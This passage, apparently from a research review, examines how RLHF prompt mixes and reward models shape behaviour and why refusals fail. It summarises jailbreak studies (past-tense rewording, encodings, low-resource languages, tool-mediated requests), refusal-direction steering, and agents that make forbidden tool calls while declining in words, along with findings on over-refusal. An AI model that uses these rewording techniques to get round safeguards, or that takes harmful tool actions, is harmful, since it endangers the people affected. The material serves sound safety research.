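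Restoring the mathematics and logic prompts helped a little, which suggests the creative prompts caused the harm. The reward model could detect large differences between answers but not small ones when it had no known solution to compare them against. Shen and colleagues suspect that a policy trained on such prompts learns crude differences early and then has trouble learning finer ones.

The rule has no special safeguard for harmful requests. Suppose the new prompts include the request for a message to trick the grandmother, and the starting model nearly always complies. The reference answer will then probably be a scam message too. If the rule drops the prompt, the model won't be trained to refuse it, but if the rule keeps the prompt, training may reward a more polished scam unless the reward model scores a refusal higher.

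Other developers also remove prompts that a model already handles well. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes sampling eight answers to each prompt and dropping prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%. Chang and colleagues were stricter when they trained their model to search the web. They began with 36,614 questions and removed those that the model could answer without searching. With search tools, the model failed all eight attempts on 15.5% of the remaining questions and succeeded every time on 31.4%. They kept only the roughly 2,200 questions that it solved one, two or three times. This rule would work badly for safety prompts because it also drops those that the model always gets wrong.

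There is some evidence that variety in the data helps, even when the amount stays the same. Jin and colleagues, who trained a Meta model on WildChat conversations, compared data from 1,268 users with the same amount of data from ten users. The model trained on more users won more often on real users' requests. This supports limits such as InstructGPT's cap of about 200 prompts per contributor, although Jin and colleagues were also teaching the model to adapt to individual tastes, for which a range of users would be especially useful.

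### Gaps in the reward model's training

A model can be trained on prompts of a certain kind and still learn the wrong behaviour for them if the reward model's training comparisons contained nothing similar.

The same can happen with familiar prompts if the answers become unfamiliar. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* explains that developers usually train the reward model on a fixed set of comparisons, and that the policy's answers move away from that set as training continues.

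In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the project that produced HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers trained policies against one reward model and checked the results with separate reward models. The scores agreed early in training, but later the separate models gave lower scores. The researchers took this as a likely sign that the reward model used for training was less reliable and easier to exploit at high rewards.

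Sun and colleagues measured how much a weaker reward model can reduce the gains from training. They first had the 8B model write fresh answers throughout training and scored them with the large reward model that served as their judge. The trained model beat its starting version 78.6% of the time on new LMSYS prompts. When they replaced the judge in training with a smaller reward model trained on its preferences, the win rate fell to 57.3%. With a 70B policy and reward model, it fell from 85.7% to 52.9%. The smaller reward model's scores kept rising during training while the judge's scores dropped.

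All the prompts in this experiment came from LMSYS, so an unfamiliar source of prompts can't explain the loss. The 8B model lost about 21 points when the reward model changed, whereas it had lost about three when the source of the prompts changed. The two experiments used different training methods, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* varied both the prompts and the reward model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that solved 46% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They trained it on 20,000 prompts from one of three sources: GSM8K's own training problems, mathematics questions from various datasets, or UltraFeedback, a broad collection of requests. They repeated this with four reward models, which had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on either UltraFeedback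 alone or a larger mixture of datasets.

Training on GSM8K's own problems helped considerably with either of the 70B reward models, and the best policy reached 62%. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, both sets of mathematics prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts. Matching the prompts to the test helped only when the reward model scored the answers accurately.

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports a more troubling case, in which the training prompts resembled the test and training made the model worse at it. RLHF improved nearly every benchmark except IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys exact instructions such as a word limit. One 8B model's IFEval score fell by 20.7 points, to 50.1%. The developers, at NVIDIA, attribute the drop to overlap in meaning between the RLHF and IFEval prompts, together with a reward model that gave more weight to qualities people like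 than to strict obedience to instructions. On this account, the overlap made the drop larger because the model practised on similar requests under a reward that did not enforce the constraints.

A later stage used programs to check the constraints. For part of its data, the developers attached constraints to 60,000 examples based on users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The finished model scored 90.2% on IFEval. Users' prompts were useful here once the developers had added constraints that the reward could check.

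The RLHF stage also improved skills outside its prompts. The developers had left out mathematics and competitive programming, along with prompts unfamiliar to the reward model, which often destabilised training. Yet the same 8B model gained 10.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The developers attribute such gains partly to less repetitive and wordy reasoning. Since the same stage damaged a skill that its prompts resembled, knowing which kinds of request are in the prompt set is a poor guide to the result unless one also knows which responses are rewarded.

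Larger reward models seem to work better on unfamiliar material. *Nemotron-Cascade* compared reward models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that smaller ones gave more weight to an answer's style than to its quality. Size may also explain why two recent recipes differ in their use of HelpSteer3 prompts. Chang and colleagues had to abandon the prompts because their 8B reward model scored them inconsistently. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes them in RLHF, but its reward model has 235 billion parameters and was trained with HelpSteer3's own method. The recipes differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

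GRPO divides by the spread of a group's rewards, which can also magnify errors in the reward. In Chang and colleagues' web search training, a language model graded the answers and sometimes gave the same answer different grades. In a group of sixteen, one answer that led the others by 0.1 would receive an advantage of 3.75, the same as one that led by a full point. The researchers ran the training with and without the division. At successive checks, the model solved between 55.8% and 64.8% of held-out questions without it and between 49.7% and 58.7% with it. Removing the division reduces the effect of small grading errors, but it can't correct a reward model that consistently scores the wrong answer higher.

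Filtering can help when the feedback is poor. When Jin and colleagues trained on answers revised to address users' complaints, performance on real users' requests improved by 2.5 points without quality filtering and by 23.4 points with it. Their filter used a reward model, among other checks, so it could also remove good examples of requests that the reward model misjudged.

### Changing the proportions

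Developers of general models must divide a limited set of prompts among many uses. After their success with GSM8K, Ivison and colleagues tried to improve a model's mathematics and coding without weakening its other skills. They added 20,000 mathematics prompts and 20,000 code prompts to UltraFeedback, then randomly cut the pool back to its original size of 60,908, so roughly 40% of the new set were additions. The overall score in the table is an average across all their tests.

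| Reward model | GSM8K, original prompts | GSM8K, new mix | Overall, original prompts | Overall, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The overall score fell slightly every time, and mathematics improved in only two of the four cases. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough, so having fewer prompts for other tasks did slight harm. Keeping all of UltraFeedback and adding all the new prompts didn't help either.

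With a Llama 3 8B model, the new mix lowered the overall score from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. Ivison and colleagues say only that the mixed prompts failed to improve performance, and they don't explain why this model's scores fell so much more. A mix that does little harm to one model may be a bad choice for another.

*Olmo 3* chose its data proportions partly by experiment. The team trained an intermediate version of the model on one dataset at a time, tracked its benchmark scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps, and occasionally tested whole mixtures. Each run took too much computing to try every combination. They settled on roughly equal amounts from each domain, with slightly more mathematics and instruction following because training on those seemed to work best. To save computing, they reused the mix developed for a 7B model on a 32B model, though the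 best mix may depend on the model.

The resulting set for the reasoning models contained 104,869 prompts:

| Domain | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 30,186 | 29% |
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 29% |
| Code | 23,110 | 22% |
| General chat | 21,387 | 20% |

Only 7,129 of these prompts, or 7%, came from WildChat. WildChat covers many languages, but the developers took only English requests that did not need reasoning. They also found a great deal of role-play. In an early collection of 57,819 general prompts, a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times and one called Monika 1,243 times. The developers limited each character to ten prompts, which cut Natsuki's appearances by more than 99%.

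These proportions reflect what improved benchmark scores and are very different from the mix of requests on a chat service, so *Olmo 3* is a counterexample to the general claim that developers copy customer traffic. But a benchmark-driven mix can also neglect rare requests, because such an experiment gives the developer no reason to include a kind of request that no benchmark tests.

Removing bad prompts may matter as much as balancing the good ones. Chang and colleagues first trained on all 112,052 prompts in HH-RLHF, and the model became noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. They then dropped every prompt whose recorded answers were missing, empty or degenerate, which removed about a third of the set. The training never used the recorded answers, so bad answers were probably a sign of bad prompts. With the smaller set, the mathematics and instruction-following scores they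 monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. Chang and colleagues give no scores for the first run, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

### Safety scores and rare requests

None of these experiments changes how often a particular kind of rare or harmful request appears in training and then tests the model on that kind. Sun and colleagues, for example, tested on 1,024 prompts from the LMSYS log, which is too few to include most rare requests.

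Shen and colleagues' test has a category for tasks unlike those in training. Pre-PPO by itself raised the large model's score in that category by 2.9 points, its biggest gain in any category. This is encouraging, but they do not describe the tasks. And when they combined Pre-PPO with early training on code and mathematics, the smaller model gained only 0.4 points on the harder test.

Ivison and colleagues come closest to testing how the prompt mix affects safe behaviour. Their safety score averages two public tests, one for toxic statements about minority groups and one for over-refusal. Changing the policy's prompts to include more mathematics and code moved this score by less than one point in both models for which they report it. This is some evidence that shifting the mix towards other skills need not erase safe behaviour, but neither prompt set was designed to vary the number of harmful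 requests.

The comparisons of answers had a much larger effect. Tülu 2 scored 91.8 on safety before preference training. After DPO on comparisons made by visitors to Arena, it scored 67.3 with data from 2023 and 58.1 with data from 2024. With HH-RLHF, whose annotators had been asked to consider harmlessness, it scored 93.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect that Arena's visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers. The datasets also have different prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the prompts and how much from the preferences.

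## Whether refusals hold on requests unlike those trained on

Those experiments changed the training but not the harmful requests. Other researchers take a request that a finished model refuses, alter its form, and check whether the model still refuses. They can rarely see which prompts the company trained on, so when the model stops refusing, they have to infer that the training lacked such requests.

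### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why refusals fail, which researchers still use. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to refuse harmful requests, but also to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. An attacker can add instructions that leave no room for a refusal, so the model cannot both follow them and refuse. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow requests in forms that it never learned to refuse.

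Only mismatched generalization depends on which requests the prompt set covers, as the formula for the ideal policy shows. In the earlier example, the starting model refused the request about the grandmother 1% of the time, and the ideal policy refused it 99.6% of the time. Suppose an attacker's added instructions cut the starting model's chance of refusing to one in a million. With the same reward and β, the ideal policy refuses only about 2% of the time, even if the prompt set is full of such requests. To raise that rate, the developer would have to reward refusals more or penalise departures from the starting model less. Under mismatched generalization, the relevant prompts are missing, and adding them could fix the fault.

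Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming and tried 28 altered forms of each. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 with none. But each model complied with at least one altered form of every request.

One form of request used a computer encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of these requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo to only 3%, mostly because the weaker model could not understand them. A more capable model can have more gaps in its refusals because it understands more forms of request. Wei and colleagues conclude that more data and larger models will not solve the problem unless safety training expands along with the model's abilities.

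The two explanations are harder to separate in practice, because extra prompts can also help with competing objectives, at least for a type of attack the developer already knows. There is evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, which Wei and colleagues count as a case of competing objectives. Claude refused every role-play attack, including some that worked on GPT-4 about half the time or more. But it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format.

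The training answers can also have gaps. Refusals in safety data nearly always come in the opening words, so the data contains almost no examples of stopping after starting to comply. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) counted 480 refusals by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model under attack, and 478 of them began within the first five tokens. The researchers trained models to switch to a refusal at any point in a harmful answer. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, six attacks had an average success rate of 8.8% after this training, compared with 70.6% after ordinary safety training, and helpfulness barely changed.

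### Questions about the past

The best-known demonstration of mismatched generalization rewords requests in plain language, without encoding them. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests in ten categories into questions about the past. They tried up to twenty versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if an AI judge considered any of the answers harmful.

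| Model | Direct request | Past tense, GPT-4 as judge | Past tense, Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% |

The direct-request figures use the GPT-4 judge. The figures depend a good deal on which judge is used, but the increase was large for every model under both judges.

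Repetition accounts for part of the increase. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of twenty independent tries would succeed about 18% of the time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each without rewording them. For half of the requests, an AI judge scored at least one answer as harmful. A single try is therefore the fairer comparison for GPT-4o, and past-tense requests still succeeded 57% of the time on one try.

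For most models, the attack worked on nearly every request about fraud, hacking or economic harm. It worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain words that mark them as harmful.

Questions about the future also got past the refusals, though less often, at a rate of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. Only the first explanation would be a gap in the training data's coverage. Under the second, a model that has learned to answer legitimate questions about past crimes may be applying that lesson too widely.

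The researchers then tested whether adding the missing prompts would help. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They measured over-refusal with 100 borderline but harmless requests on the same topics. The numbers of ordinary conversations below are calculated from the proportions they give.

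| Share of refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | About 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | About 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | About 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | About 900 | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred past-tense examples was enough to make the model refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense, including on subjects absent from those examples. This is good evidence that the model originally failed to refuse them because its training data did not cover the past tense.

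Every run used the same number of refusals, so the differences come from how many ordinary conversations were mixed in with them. A quarter of the attacks still worked with about 19,300 conversations, while none worked with 7,500, though the model then refused more than a fifth of the borderline requests. The share of the training data that covered a rare kind of request therefore mattered here, as well as the number of examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data could improve the trade-off. Their over-refusal test did not separately measure harmless questions about history, where a model trained this way might do worst.

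### Newer models and written policies

A developer can also try to make refusals depend less on the form of the training prompts. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consider the company's written policies in their chain of thought before answering, an approach it calls deliberative alignment. A policy against helping with fraud applies to fraud in any tense or language, so a model that reasons from the policy might not need training examples of each form.

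According to the GPT-4 judge, the past-tense attack succeeded on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, the earliest of these models, both released in 2024. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that many of the answers were less specific than those of earlier models and would have been less useful to an attacker. In the reasoning summaries from successful attacks, the model typically noted that the request might be harmful but judged it acceptable because it was about history. Either more prompts or a more detailed policy on historical questions might correct that judgement.

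In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. OpenAI (2025) used 60 questions the models should refuse, each in roughly twenty altered forms. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of these forms but were most vulnerable to questions reworded in the past tense. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted past-tense questions better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering, complied with them much more consistently.

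Some of these failures were mild. Asked how people had promoted racism in the past, both Claude models listed segregation laws, propaganda and biased schooling, which are also in history textbooks. But o4-mini, another reasoning model, gave a detailed account of how restaurant owners had deceived health inspectors. OpenAI checked many results by hand and concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models came from errors by the automatic grader.

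The comparison is encouraging for policy reasoning but does not isolate its effect. The Claude models were mostly reasoning in these tests too. In a separate test, where users tried to talk a mathematics tutor into giving away answers, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Opus 4 with it. The models also differ in size, data and training methods. A better-controlled experiment would train two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with the policy and one without, and test both on forms of request that neither had seen.

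OpenAI reports that GPT-5, released the same month, resists misuse substantially better, and credits its reasoning-based methods and a new safety training technique called Safe Completions. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that a newer attack partly worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, but four established attacks all failed, some because a filter blocked them before they reached the model.

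Such filters make it harder to tell what training has achieved, and they can miss the same kinds of requests that training misses. With the o1 models, OpenAI's input filter blocked an average of 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

### Refusals in other languages

Preference training can carry over well between languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite 2024 work by Dang and colleagues, who found that RLHF generalises from English to other languages, and by Li, Yong and Bach, who found the same for training against toxic text. This would explain how a model trained on mostly English safety prompts can also refuse in French or Japanese.

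Refusals carry over much less well to languages with little text online. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. They called a language high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. The low-resource group included Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba.

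| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The seven languages in between, such as Arabic, Hindi and Korean, averaged 78.9%. The models refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so even there they usually distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some degree.

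Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found even larger differences in a 14B Qwen2.5 model. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The number of speakers does not explain the pattern, since Yoruba has about nine times as many native speakers as Belarusian. However, Belarusian is close to Russian and has more language data and tools.

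Larger models seem to stay safer across languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) covers 12 European languages and concludes that safety training does not transfer reliably from English. In its experiments with multilingual safety training, a 70B Llama model kept strong safety behaviour, while smaller models struggled, especially in low-resource languages, and sometimes needed a balanced mix of languages in training. Safety training can still help where it transfers weakly. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, cites an estimate that RLHF reduces harmful output by about 20% in low-resource languages, compared with about 45% in high-resource ones.

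A missing refusal does not always mean the model helped. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into four low-resource languages and gave them to three small open models. When they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack's success rate was 96.0%. When an AI judge also scored whether the answer was specific and convincing, the rate fell to 2.7%. They read 50 answers from one of the models, and in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English.

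Aziz et al. and Ivanova both measured refusals, so their figures probably overstate how much harmful help the models gave. The gap in refusals still matters, because a model that improves at Tajik without learning to refuse in it will start giving useful answers to harmful requests. OpenAI noticed the same thing in stronger models, where the Claude models sometimes withstood requests in low-resource languages, apparently because they didn't understand them, while o3 failed on a small number of such requests.

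### Why some changes of form matter more than others

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest why refusals might carry over to other languages but not to other tenses. A model trained mostly on English seems to give a request in French nearly the same representation (the list of numbers that encodes a sentence inside the model) as its English version, so what it learned about the English request also applies to the French one. The past and present tenses mean different things, so the model has to represent them differently. This explanation fits the theoretical condition of Li, Yi and colleagues that training prompts must cover the features that matter but need not cover every wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not look inside the models to test their hypothesis.

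Other researchers have tested refusals across languages. They average a model's representations of harmful prompts, subtract the average for harmless ones, and call the difference the refusal direction (or, in Aziz and colleagues' work, the harmfulness direction). Removing this direction from the model's representations suppresses refusals, and adding it produces them. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether a direction taken from one language would work in others. According to Ivanova's summary, directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai worked almost perfectly across the languages tested, with Yoruba the main exception.

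Ivanova found that the effect varied by language. Adding the English direction reduced the Qwen model's failures from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts were clearly separate in English, less so in Belarusian, and heavily mixed in Bashkir and Tajik. This suggests that refusals fail in Tajik because the model barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

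Aziz and colleagues dispute that diagnosis as a general explanation. They took the direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time. The information that distinguishes them was therefore present, often even when the model failed to refuse. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses.

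If this is right, the model needs a lower threshold in those languages more than it needs to relearn what harm is. The researchers built a small classifier on the existing direction and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. The classifier strengthened the direction when a prompt seemed harmful and removed it when a prompt seemed harmless. This raised the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts in the low-resource languages to 54.5 points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two earlier methods.

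The two findings are broadly compatible. Ivanova's hardest languages, Bashkir and Tajik, were not among the 23, and Aziz and colleagues accept that some cases may need new learning. For developers, this means that a few dozen examples may be enough for a language the model represents well, but not for one in which it can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) also provides some direct evidence about changes of form within one language. The researchers altered the form of harmful prompts, ending with the same meaning and stance as the originals, but the model still represented the two versions differently. In 13 cases where the model refused the original but not the altered version, they used this difference to change the model's internal state, and it then refused in 12. This shows that two prompts with the same meaning can differ inside the model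 in a way that determines whether it refuses. The researchers selected these cases because the refusal had failed, so the result is little evidence of how common such failures are.

A shared representation therefore seems to help, but the altered request also has to activate the refusal strongly enough. A developer can't judge that by reading the prompt.

### Further training on ordinary prompts

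Later training on customers' requests might weaken a model's learned refusals. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) summarises several studies of chat models that found this effect. A small number of deliberately harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that harmless data also weakens it, though less, and He, Xia and Henderson looked for the harmless examples that do the most damage. Training on harmless data doesn't reward harmful answers, but demonstrations of ordinary tasks can still teach a model to comply.

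Plaut expected the same erosion in models that act through tools but did not find it. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the results of the agent's actions. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of medicine without saying how much. A safe agent asks or looks for guidance, while an unsafe one guesses the dose and changes the record.

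Plaut ran 27 models on all the tasks and had two AI judges score each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. The DPO training data were pairs of attempts at the same task with clearly different scores. Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on half the tasks and tested them on the other half, using whichever judge had not scored the training data.

All four models were unsafe to begin with, usually acting at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety remained:

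$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

S is the average safety score after each course of training. Suppose a model scores 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.3 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its persistence is (2.3 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), or 80%. Measured persistence averaged 84%, and the lowest figure for any model and setting was 64%. When Plaut reversed the order, safety training erased nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

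Plaut does not present this as a contradiction of the chat studies, and the settings differ in at least three ways.

The most important difference is probably in what counts as safe, since the chat studies measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, whereas ToolEmu mostly measures whether it takes care over legitimate ones. Tools alone don't explain the different result, because Plaut cites other studies of agents, including search agents, in which further training weakened refusals of harmful requests.

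The prompts differ too. Ordinary chat data contains few dangerous requests, so training on it gives a model little practice at refusing. Plaut's helpfulness training used the same kind of risky task as the safety training. Safety and helpfulness scores in the training data were almost unrelated, so preferring the more helpful attempt did little to consistently favour the unsafe one. Customers' prompts look more like the chat data, with few dangerous requests.

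Finally, the training methods differ. DPO compares two attempts and penalises departures from the starting model, which was already safe in Plaut's second stage, while supervised fine-tuning makes the model copy finished answers. Plaut doubts that the penalty explains why the safe behaviour persisted, because the same penalty did not prevent a large change during safety training. But Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The study also covers only one benchmark and fairly small models, and Plaut's August revision added "May" to the title.

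Plaut's results therefore offer limited reassurance to a developer who trains a chat model on customers' requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo may be a better comparison, because 98% of the examples were ordinary conversations and only 2% were refusals. Afterwards the model complied with only 2% of direct harmful requests, up from none. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not run the same training without refusals, so it is unclear how much those few examples helped. The newly taught refusals were less reliable, and 24% of the past-tense attacks still worked.

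## Whether behaviour learned in chat holds when the model uses tools

In a chat, a model that complies with the request about the grandmother only writes the text message, and the user still has to send it. An agent, a model that acts through tools, can also send the message by writing a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings, and the surrounding software carries it out. Refusal training has mostly rewarded declining in words. Giving a model tools is therefore a good test of coverage, because the harmful request can stay the same while the setting and the form of the answer change.

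### The same requests with and without tools

For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: an ordinary chat prompt, a prompt with tools, and a prompt with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. The tools' functions included placing trades, retrieving patient records and changing a student's grade. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected health data or entered "skip_approval" where an approval number belonged. The rules wrongly flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools.

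The table covers the 384 harmful requests without added pressure. The last column follows from the others.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
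| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call on requests it had refused in chat as on those it had accepted, but for Qwen the difference was small. Added pressure raised Qwen's rate of unsafe calls on refused requests from 52% to 66% and had less effect on the other models.

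Command R looks safest partly because it seldom uses tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It called one on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The versions with tools also named particular tools in the request, so the study can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the wording of each request fixed. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test for agents, and changed only the surrounding instructions and tools. These are the shares of harmful requests refused, with the average taken over eight open models:

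| Setting | Average | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Instructions that encourage tool use, but no tools | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Tools present, but an instruction to reply in words | 77% | 55% | 87% |
| Tools present, and an instruction to call them | 53% | 10% | 78% |

Telling models that they were agents had little effect on refusals. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when they were told to reply in words, and telling them to call the tools lowered refusals further. The real drop may be larger, because when tools were present the researchers counted compliance by looking for calls to the relevant tools. A harmful answer in plain words would apparently have counted as a refusal.

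Newer commercial models have the same weakness, to varying degrees. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest average failure rate without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused a harmful AgentHarm task when they ran as plain agents.

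A model can also refuse a request in its reply but still carry out the forbidden action with a tool. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces with sensitive records. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then declined the request in their final reply. This happened 219 times even with instructions to check that each action was authorised.

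This may be less of a contradiction than it sounds, because Cartagena and Teixeira judged the refusal on the reply that came after all the tool calls. A model could have opened the records, realised what they were and then declined to share them. A late refusal still prevents some of the harm when the tool only reads data, but it is no use if the tool has already sent a message or moved money.

### Why a model that refuses in chat acts with tools

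Most of the evidence suggests that models still recognise openly stated harm when a request comes with tools, so a failure to recognise it probably doesn't explain why they refuse less often. Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from a model's internal representations whether a request was harmful, with or without tools, but with tools the model refused only when the signal of harm was much stronger. Aziz and colleagues found much the same in low-resource languages.

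Gupta and colleagues found that the refusal direction's signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and that a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. Resetting the signal to its level in the matching chat prompt prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases the model made no call at all, and at least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the failure, and it seems to affect whether the model makes a call more than whether the call is safe.

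The format in which developers describe tools may be part of the cause. An agent's instructions usually list each tool in JSON, a notation with brackets and labelled fields that programs can read. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent, and its refusals fell from 58% to 3%. They then measured how well the chat refusal direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

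| Input to Llama 3.1 8B | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 |
| Agent, with tools described in JSON | 0.740 |
| Agent, with the same tools described in plain text | 0.885 |
| Agent, with JSON descriptions made of nonsense words | 0.776 |

Most of the loss in separation came from the JSON notation. Plain descriptions of the same tools restored much of the separation, while meaningless tools in JSON reduced it nearly as much as real ones. Two other models showed a similar pattern.

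Pan and colleagues used this to build a safeguard in which the model judges the request with the tools described in plain text before it sees the JSON. Across four models, including GPT-5.4 mini, the average refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. With the tools left in JSON during the same check, the rate rose only to 45.0%.

Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use may have taught models to associate this notation with taking action. The fault would then be in the prompt set, which would have contained many prompts that called for using tools and few or none that called for a refusal. A developer who copied the requests that customers send to agents could easily end up with such a set, since most of those requests are legitimate. Pan and colleagues did not examine any training data, so the suggestion remains untested.

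Sometimes the model fails to notice the harm because nobody has stated it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where they could recognise the danger only by combining information from different screens. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, the general-purpose models took the harmful action in only 1.1% to 22.0% of cases. Without that sentence, the rate was 16 to 81 percentage points higher. The agents would act on a warning but did not infer the hazard themselves. Training on more chat prompts with openly harmful requests would probably help them little, because they already respond well when the request states the harm.

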